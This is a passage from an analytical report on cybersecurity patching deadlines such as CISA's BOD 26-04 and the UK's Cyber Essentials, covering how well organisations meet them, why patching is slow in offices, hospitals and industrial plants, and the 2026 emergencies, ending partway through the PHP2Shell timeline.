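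Cyber Essentials, the NCSC's certificate, kept its 14-day patch deadline when the scheme changed in April 2026. IASME, the company that runs the scheme, had announced the changes in its *Important Update* (2026) on 12 February, almost two months before Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview. The NCSC's advice has changed more than the certificate. Its *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, from May 2026, warns that skilled people can use AI to exploit the industry's backlog of neglected technical problems at scale. According to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*, the agency wants updates installed by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems. It also wants operators to patch at once if attackers are already using a critical flaw, especially on an internet-facing system.

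The NCSC's recommended patching times appear to have fallen from days to hours. The security company Qualys (2024) described 30 days as six times longer than the NCSC recommended for internet-facing software, which implies five days. In December 2026, Adkins reported in *How quickly should you install security updates?* that the NCSC now recommends patching internet-facing systems within hours. Adkins works for a firm that sells help with certification, and Security Affairs describes the urgent cases more narrowly. Either way, a British firm can keep its certificate while patching far more slowly than the NCSC advises.

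Britain's financial regulators are moving away from fixed patching cycles. On 19 November 2026, the Bank of England and two other regulators published non-binding practices on AI and cyber risk. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that they want firms to look for weaknesses continuously, starting with outward-facing systems, because attackers with advanced AI can exploit flaws within hours or days. They also encourage "hot patching", which installs updates automatically without interrupting the service. In a survey by two of the regulators, 64% of respondents said that awareness of frontier AI had increased management's attention to patching more than to any other area. Continuous monitoring suits fast attacks better than a monthly check, but inspectors will find it harder to judge whether a firm has done enough than to check whether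 it patched within 14 days.

Other governments have given similar advice. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* tells organisations to treat serious flaws as urgent incidents rather than routine maintenance. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* recommends frequent patching, starting with internet-facing systems.

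### How deadlines spread without a law

PCI DSS applies to businesses around the world, though it is not a law in most places. Card companies impose it on banks, and banks write it into their contracts with merchants. A merchant that ignores it can face fines passed on by its bank or eventually lose the ability to take cards.

Other deadlines also spread through supply chains. A firm seeking Cyber Essentials must include its cloud services in the assessment. If a cloud provider handles the patching, the firm must make sure the provider has committed to the requirements in a contract or a document the contract refers to, so each certified customer gives the provider a reason to meet the 14-day deadline. In Australia, most government and defence organisations must reach the second maturity level, according to *Essential Eight* by the IT supplier Touchpoint. Touchpoint expects contracts to require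 more industries to meet the model.

Public bodies also borrow from one another. Britain's Ministry of Justice uses the same 14-day limit in its security policy, while allowing for systems that need serious patches within seven days. *Baseline for Vulnerability Management*, from the Western Australian government's security centre (WA SOC), adopts the NCSC's principles, including its recommended times. CERT-In tells Indian organisations to prioritise "Known Exploited Vulnerabilities", apparently meaning CISA's catalog, so a listing decision in the United States can change what an Indian company patches first.

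Auditors can give voluntary guidance more force. CERT-In recommends independent audits by firms it has approved. If an auditor finds that an exploited flaw has been open for two weeks, they can compare that with the 12 hours in the guidance, even though no law sets that limit.

Insurers have a direct financial interest in how fast companies patch, and they already ask about it when companies apply for cover. Rosanes (2026), in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise*, expects BOD 26-04 to give them a more precise measure, because underwriters often refer to government benchmarks. He was writing two days after CISA issued the directive, so this is a forecast, not evidence that insurers have changed their terms. Claims data give insurers a reason to focus on VPNs, which staff use to connect from home. In one report he cites, nearly three in four ransomware attacks in 2025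 began with a VPN, and the average claim rose 16% to $508,000. Some of those attackers may have used stolen passwords rather than a software flaw.

Organizations that copy a deadline may leave out its conditions. If an insurer asked applicants whether they fix all critical flaws within three days, it would be holding them to a stricter standard than CISA sets for federal agencies, even though they may have far fewer staff.

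## Do organisations meet the deadlines?

Most organisations take longer to fix an exploited flaw than most of these rules would allow. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), organisations fully remediated only 26% of the KEV flaws on their systems in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. The median time to full remediation rose from 32 days to 43.

The sample covers more than 13,000 organisations and every KEV flaw that scanners found on their systems, including some years old. It doesn't measure compliance with BOD 22-01, the directive then in force, which bound only about a hundred federal civilian agencies. Even if all of them were in the sample, they would make up less than 1% of it. Verizon also counts from the day a scanner detects the flaw, while CISA set its due dates from the day it listed the flaw.

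When CISA announced BOD 26-04, two of its officials cited Verizon's figures as evidence that defenders were struggling, CyberScoop reports. CISA also has data on federal agencies but has published much less of it.

### What "fully" means

Verizon counts a flaw as fully remediated only when the organisation has patched every affected machine. Suppose a company runs the invented file-server program on 100 machines, patches 99 within nine days and overlooks the last until day 43. Its time to full remediation is 43 days. If the last machine is still unpatched at the end of the year, the flaw counts as partially remediated. In 2025, 58% of flaws were partially remediated. For another 16%, up from 12% in 2024, organisations had not patched a single machine.

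The measure also gets harder to meet as the number of machines grows. If a company has a 95% chance of patching each machine by the end of the year, independently of the others, it has a 60% chance of patching all of ten machines and a 36% chance of patching all of twenty. The share of fully remediated flaws can therefore fall sharply even if companies are as careful as before.

Patching looks much faster when each flaw on each machine is counted separately, as an "instance". The security company Qualys gave Verizon more than a billion such records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), written for Qualys, reports that the median time from detecting an instance to closing it held steady at nine days. The difference between nine days and 43 comes largely from the last few machines to be patched.

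*Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), by Tenable, another company that contributed data, reports that in nearly all product categories, more than half of the affected machines were unremediated on average. Development tools did worst, followed by virtualisation software and tools for managing computers remotely. By contrast, only 35% of the instances in Qualys's records were still open after 28 days. One likely reason is that widely installed programs, many of which update themselves, make up most of a count of instances, whereas Tenable's averages give more weight to specialised software.

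### More flaws or slower patching?

The median organisation had 16 different KEV flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The typical organisation may have completely fixed about four flaws in each year (38% of 11, then 26% of 16), leaving more unfinished in 2025. This estimate is rough because the percentages are for the whole sample and may not hold for the median organisation.

Qualys's records support the same explanation. The table combines the totals and percentages that Verizon published; the other figures follow from them.

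| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instances of KEV flaws | 68.7 million | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Share open after 28 days | about 45% | 27% | 35% |
| Number open after 28 days | 31 million | about 80 million | 184 million |
| Number closed within 28 days | about 38 million | about 216 million | about 343 million |

From 2024 to 2025, the number of instances rose by 78%, while the number that organisations closed within 28 days rose by only 59%, so the remediation rate fell. Verizon says the number of organisations hardly changed, but each may have owned more machines or scanned more of them. The increase in instances probably explains much of the fall in the rate, but the flaws of 2025 may also have been in products that are harder to patch.

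Over four years, the share of instances still open after seven days stayed between 60% and 70%, regardless of the volume or the maturity of the organisation. Verizon suggests that this may be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a limit that no organisation can exceed with current methods. Beardsley, writing for runZero, concludes that it is unrealistic to expect a large enterprise to deal with every KEV flaw on any human timescale.

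Such a limit would be a problem for a three-day rule, but the data don't establish one. They show how fast organisations patched when most had no legal deadline and federal agencies usually had two or three weeks. They don't show how fast an organisation could patch a handful of flaws if it put the others aside, which is what BOD 26-04 asks for. Abbasi goes further than Verizon and argues that only automated remediation can close the gap, not additional staff, tools or process improvements. Qualys sells products for automated remediation. Its records show a ninefold rise in the instances closed within 28 days between 2022 and 2025, so whatever limit exists is not on the total amount of patching.

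### The federal record

CISA's figures for federal agencies look better, but the most detailed ones date from 2023. CISA reported that by then agencies had remediated more than 12 million KEV findings since November 2021, over 7 million of them in 2023. The percentage of KEV flaws that stayed open for 45 days or more had fallen by 72%. According to The Record, CISA's Eric Goldstein testified that agencies' exposure to KEV flaws reachable from the internet fell by 79% between fiscal years 2022 and 2023, even though the catalog grew.

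These figures don't show what share of flaws agencies fixed by the due date, or how late they fixed the rest. Forty-five days is about three times the usual two-week limit, so an agency could miss every such deadline by a month without adding to CISA's count. The figures also omit the starting share, so a 72% decrease could mean a drop from 50% to 14% or from 5% to 1.4%.

Agencies mitigated about 2,500 of 3,600 flaws, or 69%, within the 2015 directive's 30-day limit, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO cited this as evidence that the directives worked, ExecutiveGov reports. The organisations in Qualys's records, few of them under any CISA order, closed 73% of KEV instances within 28 days in 2024 and 65% in 2025. The comparison is loose because the flaws and the decade differ, but 69% is not obviously better than what organisations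 manage without an order.

Each agency also has an inspector general, an internal watchdog that audits its security every year. These audits mostly rate how well the agency organises its security. The Environmental Protection Agency's watchdog, EPA OIG (2026), describes 20 core metrics and five maturity levels, from "ad hoc" to "optimized". An agency can get a good rating and still patch late. In an older audit of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA, the inspector general gave the department level 4 of 5 for protecting its systems. HSToday reports that in the same audit the inspector general found late patches for critical and high-risk flaws on some workstations and network equipment, and inaccurate figures in monthly scorecards.

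The most recent audit of a CISA directive had the least favourable results. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) covers a DHS inspector general's report on BOD 25-01, which required agencies to adopt secure settings for their cloud services by June 2025. Of 102 agencies, 88 missed the deadline, and 78 were still not fully compliant in February 2026. Some had not blocked outdated login methods or required a second proof of identity.

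Changing cloud settings is a different task from patching, and the audit counted an agency as non-compliant if it had left out even one mandatory policy. But the result does show that agencies can miss a binding deadline by eight months or more without CISA being able to stop them. The inspector general blamed CISA's lack of enforcement power, which is plausible, though the audit had no comparison group of agencies that faced penalties.

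According to The Stack, as far back as 2018 the DHS official responsible for cybersecurity said she was not sure how to make directives binding, and that "we don't have the authority" to impose fines.

### Do deadlines make patching faster?

The best evidence that organisations meet the deadlines comes from CISA's 2023 figures. Federal agencies cut the percentage of flaws in the KEV catalog that stayed open for 45 days or more by 72%, while state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure cut it by only 31%. The latter group had signed up for CISA's scanning service, which warned them about their own systems, and could read the same catalog, but no directive bound them. For example, if both groups had started with 20% of flaws open that long, the share would have dropped to 5.6% in federal agencies and 13.8% in the other organisations.

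A warning alone therefore cannot easily explain the difference, but other things can. Agencies may have started with a larger backlog of flaws that were easy to fix. They also had federal monitoring tools, and infrastructure operators often run equipment that is hard to take out of service. However, the comparison group had volunteered for scanning and was probably more attentive than most, which would make the mandate's effect look smaller than it was. The figures suggest that the order helped, but they can't show by how much.

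Comparisons between listed and unlisted flaws are weaker evidence. CISA reported that KEV flaws took an average of nine days less to fix than others, and 36 days less on internet-facing systems. The security-ratings company Bitsight found a much wider gap in 2024, when it scanned more than a million companies, schools, local governments and other bodies. Their median time to fix a flaw was 174 days if CISA had listed it and 621 days if not. They therefore fixed listed flaws about 3.5 times as fast, but Proteus Cyber's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 35 times faster than others* omits the decimal point.

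The federal deadline can explain little of the gap Bitsight found, because it bound very few of those organisations. A KEV listing is also a warning that news sites repeat, and it prompts security products to mark the flaw as urgent. Listed flaws also tend to be easier to fix, since CISA lists a flaw only if there is a clear action for the operator to take. The unlisted flaws include thousands that nobody is attacking, which operators can sensibly leave for later.

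A fairer test would compare listed flaws with unlisted ones that attackers were also exploiting, in similar products and with patches available. VulnCheck's larger catalog could supply the unlisted ones. Another test could use CISA's varying due dates. If agencies fixed flaws with a seven-day limit much faster than flaws with a 21-day limit, and companies outside the directive showed a smaller difference, the deadline would be the likely cause of the agencies' larger difference.

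In Qualys's data for 2025, organisations had patched 12% of KEV instances before CISA listed the flaw. That share was down from 17% in 2024, although the number patched early rose from 48.9 million to 63.7 million. The catalog cannot have caused this early patching, so a study that credits CISA with every quick repair of a listed flaw would exaggerate the catalog's effect.

*Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) also tested warnings that carry no authority. It scanned 129 organisations in March 2026, of which 43 then received a single emailed report about their weaknesses and 86 received none. A second scan in November covered 123 of the organisations and rechecked 44 serious findings in the emailed group and 35 in the other. The email had made no measurable difference. With so few findings, the study could have missed a modest effect, and one email from researchers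 is a much weaker signal than a listing that every security vendor repeats. The result is still some evidence that information alone does not produce fast repairs.

*CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) finds that regulated sectors such as healthcare and telecommunications fix critical flaws faster, and presumes that regulation is the reason. Those sectors may also differ from others in budget, software and security team size. The study's median remediation time for critical flaws is 1,668 days, more than four and a half years, so it evidently measures something quite different from typical patching speed in Verizon's data.

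The evidence suggests that mandates speed up patching modestly. None of it tests whether cutting a deadline from two weeks to three days speeds up patching further. A shorter deadline might make agencies do urgent repairs sooner, or they might work at the same pace and miss the deadline more often.

### What a compliance figure can hide

An agency can report perfect compliance while leaving vulnerable machines on its network. Suppose it has 100 affected servers but knows of only 95, and patches all of those on time. Its compliance rate is 100%, although five servers are still open to attack. If it then improves its scanning and finds the other five after their due date, its rate drops to 95%, even though finding them has made the agency safer.

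BOD 26-04 could discourage agencies from looking for flaws, because the time limit for fixing an unlisted flaw starts when an agency finds it on one of its own systems. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) argues that the federal dashboard reduces this danger. Monitoring tools send data to the dashboard whatever the agency decides about repairs, so CISA would notice if an agency started scanning less. This works only for machines the tools can reach. GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) reviewed the monitoring programme at 23 agencies and called for improvements.

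Compliance figures also record whether a patch is in place, not whether the system is safe. Under the 2021 deadline, a dashboard would have shown the invented file server as fixed on time even if the intruder still had an administrator account. A count of completed forensic triages would not show how thorough each search was. Conversely, if an operator has isolated a server but not patched it, a scanner inside the network may keep reporting an open flaw that outsiders can no longer reach.

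Averages and medians give little information about the machines an organisation patches last. The median repair time stays at nine days whether the slowest machines are patched after two months or never. In Qualys's data for 2025, the share of open instances levelled off at about 9%, or 47 million, which nobody seems likely to fix soon.

Attackers can wait for such machines. Verizon looked at 991 KEV flaws with recorded attack activity in the previous 12 months and found that nearly half were attacked on 96% of days on average. Four-fifths of those flaws had CVE identifiers from before 2024. Patching 99 of 100 servers removes most of an organisation's exposure, but an attacker may need only the remaining one to get in.

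### Are agencies ready for 7 December 2026?

With the deadline two days away, neither CISA nor any auditor appears to have published how many agencies are ready. The closest precedent is BOD 25-01, which only 14 of 102 agencies fully met on time. Agencies have had more practice with KEV deadlines, so they may well do better this time, but they have never had to meet a three-day limit routinely across their whole networks.

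Some agencies will depend on CISA for help with forensic triage, so its loss of experienced staff could leave them short-handed too. Lindsey Cerkovnik, CISA's vulnerability response chief, was due to leave and start a new job in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). CISA is also rebuilding after staffing cuts and has a year-long schedule for reviewing its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

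Even once figures for the new deadlines exist, a single compliance rate could be very misleading. In the agency where CISA tried out the rules, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day limit. If that agency missed every three-day deadline and met all the others, it could still report 99% compliance. CISA would have to publish the three-day results separately to show whether the rule works.

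## Why does patching take so long, above all in critical infrastructure?

Installing a patch on one machine often takes only minutes and a restart, but the work before and after can take weeks. The operator has to find the affected machines, obtain the patch, test it, get permission to interrupt a service, and check that everything still runs. In a power plant or waterworks, each of these steps is harder, and sometimes the manufacturer has no patch.

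### The steps in an office network

Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022), in *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, studied an Australian state health agency and the contractor that patched its 1,500 servers. The agency planned about a month for a routine patch:

| Step | Planned completion, counted from release |
| --- | --- |
| Learn about the patch and download it | 2 days |
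| Find the affected servers and rank the flaws | 1 week |
| Test the patch | 2 weeks |
| Get approval, schedule downtime and install | 4 weeks |
| Verify the result and repair any problems | Next monthly cycle |

Even if every step went to plan, the agency would finish testing on day 14, the last day Britain's Cyber Essentials allows for installation.

Of 232 completed patching tasks from 2016 to 2021, 132 ran late. About 54% of the delays arose during deployment, when staff get approval, schedule downtime and install the patch. Testing accounted for only 15%, but those delays averaged 3.6 months. The tasks come from the minutes of patching meetings, which probably overrepresent patches that caused trouble, so they are most useful for showing what goes wrong.

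The most common cause of delay was poor coordination. In one case, an agency and its contractor planned to replace old versions of Internet Explorer in a week but took 11 months, partly because the contractor was waiting for one of the agency's teams to approve a quote.

Delays can start with finding the affected machines, which requires an operator to know what it owns. Outside scans help, but IANS Research reports that many US agencies had blocked the addresses CISA scans from, and BOD 26-04 orders agencies to stop blocking them. Ranking the flaws has also become harder. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that since 15 April 2026, the NVD has prioritized flaws in the KEV catalog and a few other groups when adding details to CVE records. Operators may have to work out the severity of other flaws themselves.

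Operators can easily get a patch if the maker delivers it directly. But many cloud programs run in containers, packages that bundle a program with the other software it needs, and someone has to rebuild the package before a fix reaches the operator. The University of Maryland's *UMD Study Finds Critical Cloud Security Patches Often Never Reach Their Destination* describes an analysis of more than 750,000 container images over six years, in which fixes were often delayed for weeks and some never arrived.

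Testing is less thorough than official guidance assumes. *Not as easy as just update* (2024) surveyed 220 system administrators in 2021, and only 36% had a dedicated test environment. About half used staged deployment, installing the patch on a few machines and watching for problems before patching the rest. Another 12% did no testing. Staged deployment needs little equipment but takes time, because some faults appear only after days of normal use. A three-day deadline leaves time for one or two short stages.

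The next step is getting permission to interrupt a service. In the same survey, 72% of administrators usually or always agreed a time with the people affected. The Australian agency needed its hospitals' approval because patches usually meant restarting servers. In May 2019, staff asked to move one server's maintenance hours because a backup was slowing the patching, and five weeks later they were still waiting for an answer. Later that year, the agency banned changes to some systems from 15 November to 3 December, a period six times as long as CISA's shortest deadline.

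Installation can overrun too. On one day in 2017, the contractor had completed only 72.9% of its scheduled installations by late morning and had to ask for two more maintenance periods.

These delays vary greatly with the kind of machine. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* examined 52 exploited flaws and found that the median repair time on laptops and other staff computers was consistently under 14 days, because automatic patching works well there. For a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE, the software that runs many routers, the average repair time was 263 days, although attackers had been using the flaw for a month before its disclosure. Delays also vary by software maker. An older study, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3*, found that firms typically took 15 times as long to fix half of their flaws in Oracle, HP and IBM products as in Microsoft's.

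Surveys suggest that some organisations now patch much faster. Enterprise Security Tech reports that in a survey by Adaptiva, which sells patching software, the share deploying patches within six days rose from 15% in 2023 to 59% in 2026. Firms may be describing how fast they patch most of their machines rather than all of them. Another survey, of more than 900 security staff, found that only 9% of organisations patch critical flaws within 24 hours (Alger, 2026, *Only 9% of Organizations Patch Critical Vulnerabilities in 24 Hours*). Progress is probably greatest on staff computers, whereas CISA's three-day rule mostly concerns internet-facing servers and routers, where patching is slower.

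### What a bad patch can cost

Administrators have good reason to test patches before installing them. On 14 April 2026, Microsoft released a security update that sent some domain controllers into repeated restarts. These servers check passwords for a whole Windows network, so when they fail, staff may be unable to log in to anything. According to Microsoft's *April 19, 2026—KB5091571 (OS Build 25398.2276) Out-of-band* (2026), the problem affected only networks with several domains and a particular tool for managing administrators' access. Microsoft released a fix on 19 April, but a three-day deadline would have required operators to install the original update by 17 April.

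Security updates have repeatedly caused problems like this. According to Tom's Hardware, April updates disrupted domain controllers three years in a row. In October 2026, updates for three versions of Windows Server broke some functions of System Center Virtual Machine Manager (SCVMM), which many companies use to manage their virtual machines. Microsoft's *Windows Server October 2026 monthly security updates impact SCVMM environments* (2026) set out a solution on 3 November.

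It is harder to say how often patches fail. *Not as easy as just update* cites a 2007 survey in which 50 administrators put the average failure rate at 8.6%, but that figure is old and relies on memory. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) provides a more exact but narrower measure of how often Linux kernel developers have to correct earlier fixes. For every 100 fixes to flaws with a CVE, they made about six follow-up fixes within 180 days. Among kernel fixes of all kinds, those that changed one or two lines led to about two follow-ups per 100 within two years, compared with 23 for those that changed 41 to 80 lines.

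A flaw may need a follow-up fix because the first one left part of it open, even if that fix caused no outage. An operator who installed only the first fix has complied with the deadline but is still vulnerable. An earlier study of 682 open-source projects by Li and Paxson, which Beale summarises, estimated that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and 5% introduced a new fault. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) therefore advises users to install all the patches for a flaw in the order of their release. The operator then has to repeat the same steps for each follow-up fix.

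A faulty update can also be extremely expensive when it reaches everybody at once. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) cites an estimate that the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 would cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion. The cause was a routine update to security software, not a patch for a flaw, but the outage is the kind of failure that staged deployment is meant to prevent.

Airlines, banks and workplaces had a string of outages in November 2026. Several experts suspect hurried patching, but the causes remain unclear (The Straits Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026). Former security officials similarly warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, 2026). The suspicion is plausible, but the outages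 are weak evidence against short deadlines until investigators publish the causes.

Waiting to install a patch lets other people discover its faults first. In 2002, Beattie and colleagues calculated that the best times to install a patch were 10 and 30 days after release, by which time vendors had often corrected faulty patches. Attackers are faster now, so the best time for an exposed server is probably much earlier, but administrators still have to weigh the risk of a faulty patch against the risk of an attack.

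Suppose that installing a patch on the first day carries a 5% risk of an outage, and waiting ten days lowers it to 1%. If an outage costs $20,000, waiting saves $800 on average. If a break-in costs $1 million, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during those ten days is below 0.08%. Attackers never use most flaws, so the chance may well be that low for a typical one, but it is very unlikely to be that low for a listed flaw on a public server. If a failed patch would instead stop a factory at a cost of $2 million, waiting saves $80,000 on average, and the threshold rises to 8%. An industrial operator can therefore be right to delay a patch that an office should install immediately.

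### Power plants, water works and factories

Operational technology (OT) refers to computers that control physical processes, such as opening a valve or starting a turbine. Some of these processes run for months without stopping, so a patch that requires a restart has to wait for a planned outage.

Patching control systems is difficult for reasons besides finding the time. Suppliers often guarantee their systems only with software versions they have tested, so a plant that installs a Windows patch before the supplier has tested it may lose support. After a change, engineers may have to prove again that the safety functions work, for instance that a boiler still shuts down when the pressure gets too high. Controllers can also stay in use long after their makers stop supporting them. Some are at remote sites, so a technician has to drive out to install the patch. The Australian health agency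 had a milder problem with remote sites. Patching its rural servers was so slow that it overran the permitted hours, and a two-week task to improve this took seven months.

*Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) used internet-wide scans to examine industrial devices and found that their owners often do not keep them up to date. The study suggests downtime as a reason but did not test this. It covered only devices that anyone can reach over the internet, whose owners may be less careful than most.

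Many industrial flaws have no patch to install. Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a summary of the industrial security company's annual report, states that 25% of the advisories it examined for 2025 offered neither a patch nor a mitigation; another Dragos summary (2026) gives 26%. The share without a patch is at least that large, because some advisories offer only a mitigation. In several investigations, Dragos told vendors about flaws that attackers were already using, then waited more than 90 days for public disclosure while attacks continued elsewhere. A deadline that starts with publication would not have applied during that time.

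The number of advisories is also rising. CISA published 508 on industrial control systems in 2025, 20% more than the year before, according to EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026).

Plants also run a lot of ordinary office software, which has its own flaws. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025) reviewed all 1,391 flaws in the KEV catalog as of 1 August 2025. Only two were in software explicitly classed as industrial control software, but the paper estimates that 65% of the flaws could plausibly occur in industrial settings, mainly because engineers' and operators' computers run Windows, browsers and PDF viewers. The 65% is better read as an upper estimate, because a language model sorted the products into categories and "plausibly" is a generous test.

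The makers of this software seldom give a plant that cannot patch specific instructions for protecting its systems. Huff and colleagues found such instructions for only 13% of the flaws. A browser maker can assume that nearly all its customers will update, so it has little reason to write instructions for the few who cannot.

Most industrial flaws can wait, though. Dragos judged that 3% of those it assessed for 2025 needed immediate action, 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or for other protective measures, and 27% were not worth fixing. EmberOT found confirmed attack tools for only 29 of 2,203 industrial flaws with high or critical scores from 2024 and 2025. Both companies sell help with deciding which flaws matter. Attacks inside plants also easily go unnoticed, and Dragos found adequate monitoring in only 46% of the industrial networks it assessed. But even if attackers were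 using ten times as many flaws as EmberOT could confirm, they would not be using most of the 2,203.

The exceptions tend to be in machines that a plant can patch sooner than its controllers. AZURITE, a group that Dragos tracks, targets the workstations engineers use to reprogram controllers and quickly adopts published exploit code. Restarting a workstation does not usually stop a turbine, so a plant gains little from setting the same deadline for workstations and controllers.

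### One water utility, from advisory to outage

On 28 July 2026, CISA published an advisory on several flaws in a Siemens S7-1500 industrial controller. Siemens was still preparing some of the fixes and, in the meantime, recommended countermeasures, according to the summary posted by CERT@VDE, a German centre for industrial security.

Suppose a water utility uses this controller to run pumps and chemical dosing at its treatment plant, and has others at 12 remote pumping stations. The dates after 28 July are invented.

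| Date | Event | Days from patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 July 2026 | CISA publishes the advisory | −49 |
| 4 August | The utility has found all 13 controllers and restricted access to them | −42 |
| 15 September | Siemens releases the patch | 0 |
| 13 October | The firm that built the control system approves the patch | 28 |
| 10 November | The utility finishes testing on a spare controller | 56 |
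| 1 February 2027 | The yearly outage begins and engineers patch the plant's controller | 139 |
| 26 February | A technician patches the last pumping station | 164 |

Approval and testing took 56 days, and then the utility waited another 83 days for the outage. Even if approval and testing had taken half as long, the utility would still have installed the patch on 1 February. But if testing had lasted into March, it would have had to pay for an extra shutdown or wait until 2028. A plant with two parallel treatment lines is much better off because engineers can patch one while the other keeps running.

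BOD 26-04 does not bind water utilities. If it did, a three-day limit would have required the utility to install the new software by 18 September, before anyone had checked that the dosing pumps still stopped when they should. A power utility under NERC's CIP-007 could legally follow the longer schedule if it documented that schedule in a dated mitigation plan.

Hospitals face a similar choice with scanners, infusion pumps and other medical devices. These may work for many years after support for their software has ended, and the hospital usually needs the manufacturer's approval before it changes anything. At the Australian agency, most of the outdated systems ran critical medical services, so replacing them was risky too. Sorting out their links to other software sometimes took months. Cyentia Institute found that healthcare organisations took five times as long as the leading industries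 to close flaws. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* instead places healthcare among the faster sectors, though the repair times it reports are unusually long.

### When flaws arrive faster than staff can fix them

Even an organisation that handles each patch well can fall behind if there are too many patches. For example, a team that can close 500 flaws a month keeps up if it receives 480, but if it receives 700, its backlog grows by 200 a month, or 2,400 in a year.

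Such backlogs are older than the recent rise in AI-discovered flaws. At 12 firms in Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2* (2019), half of the flaws were still open after 90 days and 18% after a year. The institute's next volume found that a typical organisation, whatever its size, can fix only about one in ten of its flaws. If this is a monthly rate, the number of flaws a team fixes grows with its backlog instead of staying fixed at 500. A team that receives 700 new flaws a month and closes 10% of its open ones will see its backlog level off at 7,000, because it will then be closing as many as arrive.

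Real organisations probably fall between the two, since yearly repairs in Qualys's records rose steeply, which does not look like a fixed ceiling.

The demand for patching has kept growing in 2026. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to Qualys figures in The Straits Times. Operators' work grew by less than that because one update can contain hundreds of fixes, but each update changes more of the system, so testers have more to check. Linux kernel developers fixed 8,283 flaws with CVEs in the first eleven months of 2026, compared with about 3,000 a year in 2024 and 2025. In Beale's model, total repair work rises to about two and a half times its former level if older code keeps receiving fixes at the mid-2026 rate.

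Priority classes are the usual answer. Suppose the team with 700 new flaws a month adopts CISA's classes, and that they divide up as in CISA's trial at one agency, where 1% needed a fix within three days and about 60% could wait for the next upgrade. An urgent flaw takes more work than a routine one, because staff may have to patch at night and look for intruders. Assume it takes as much as 20 routine flaws:

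| Class | Flaws per month | Work, in routine flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three days | 7 | 140 |
| Two weeks to two months | 273 | 273 |
| Next upgrade | 420 | 0 until the upgrade |
| Total | 700 | 413 |

The team can do 500 units of work, so it now keeps up, which it could not do when it treated all 700 alike. But the margin is small. With 12 urgent flaws a month instead of seven, the work rises to 508 units, and the team starts to fall behind on the middle class of flaws. With more than 25, it cannot finish even the urgent ones, despite sorting flaws into classes.

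The team can start missing deadlines much sooner if urgent flaws arrive together. In three days, it can do about 50 units of work, enough for two urgent flaws. If three arrive on the same day, it misses a deadline even if it drops everything else and the rest of the month is quiet. An operator that must meet three-day deadlines therefore needs capacity that sits unused most of the time, or staff it can borrow quickly from other work.

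Deferred flaws can also become urgent later. After a year without an upgrade, the team would have about 5,000 of them. If CISA then listed 1% of these, the team would have to fix 50 flaws within 14 days, or within three days in the worst cases. The team can reduce this risk by upgrading more often, but every upgrade needs testing and downtime.

Losing staff has much the same effect as receiving more flaws. If the team shrank by a fifth and its capacity fell to 400, it could not do the 413 units of work even with the priority classes. AFCEA reports that US civilian agencies have been through severe cuts under President Trump and his Department of Government Efficiency. The effect will depend on who left as well as how many. A smaller team may make little difference to an agency whose updates are mostly automatic, but an agency that lost the only engineer who understood an old system may have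 nobody willing to risk patching it.

CISA has also had cuts, and Trump did not nominate a new head until November 2026, when he chose Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, Nextgov reports. Because many agencies use the same products, one listing can create urgent work for dozens of them on the same day. A smaller CISA would have to choose which agencies to help first.

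## What happened in the emergencies of 2026?

CISA set three-day deadlines for the flaws behind three emergencies in 2026. In June, criminals stole data from universities through a flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft that Oracle had not yet announced. In September, the same group broke into the FBI's jobs site, apparently through the same flaw, after a contractor had failed to install a patch. In October, in the best-documented case, the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws that endangered a large part of the web.

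### PHP2Shell

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites run on PHP, including those built with WordPress and Drupal. The two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in.

The first flaw arose when PHP stopped a request for exceeding its memory limit. If this happened at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), researchers used this flaw to take over servers that ran PHP inside the Apache web server with default settings. The attack worked before any of the website's own code had run, so the site's owner could not have prevented it by writing better code. The second flaw could make PHP use memory left over from an earlier visitor's request.

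| Date | Event | Days from patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the first signs of the memory flaw | More than 650 before |
| 30 July 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an AI-assisted audit | −83 |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw | −71 |
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy machine records an attempted attack | −4 |
| 20 October | The two CVE numbers leak | −1 |
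| 21 October | PHP releases the patches | 0 |
| 25 October | Several outside experts have found ways to exploit the flaws | 4 |
| 26 October | CISA lists both flaws | 5 |
| 29 October | Federal agencies' deadline | 8 |

### Why the patch took so long

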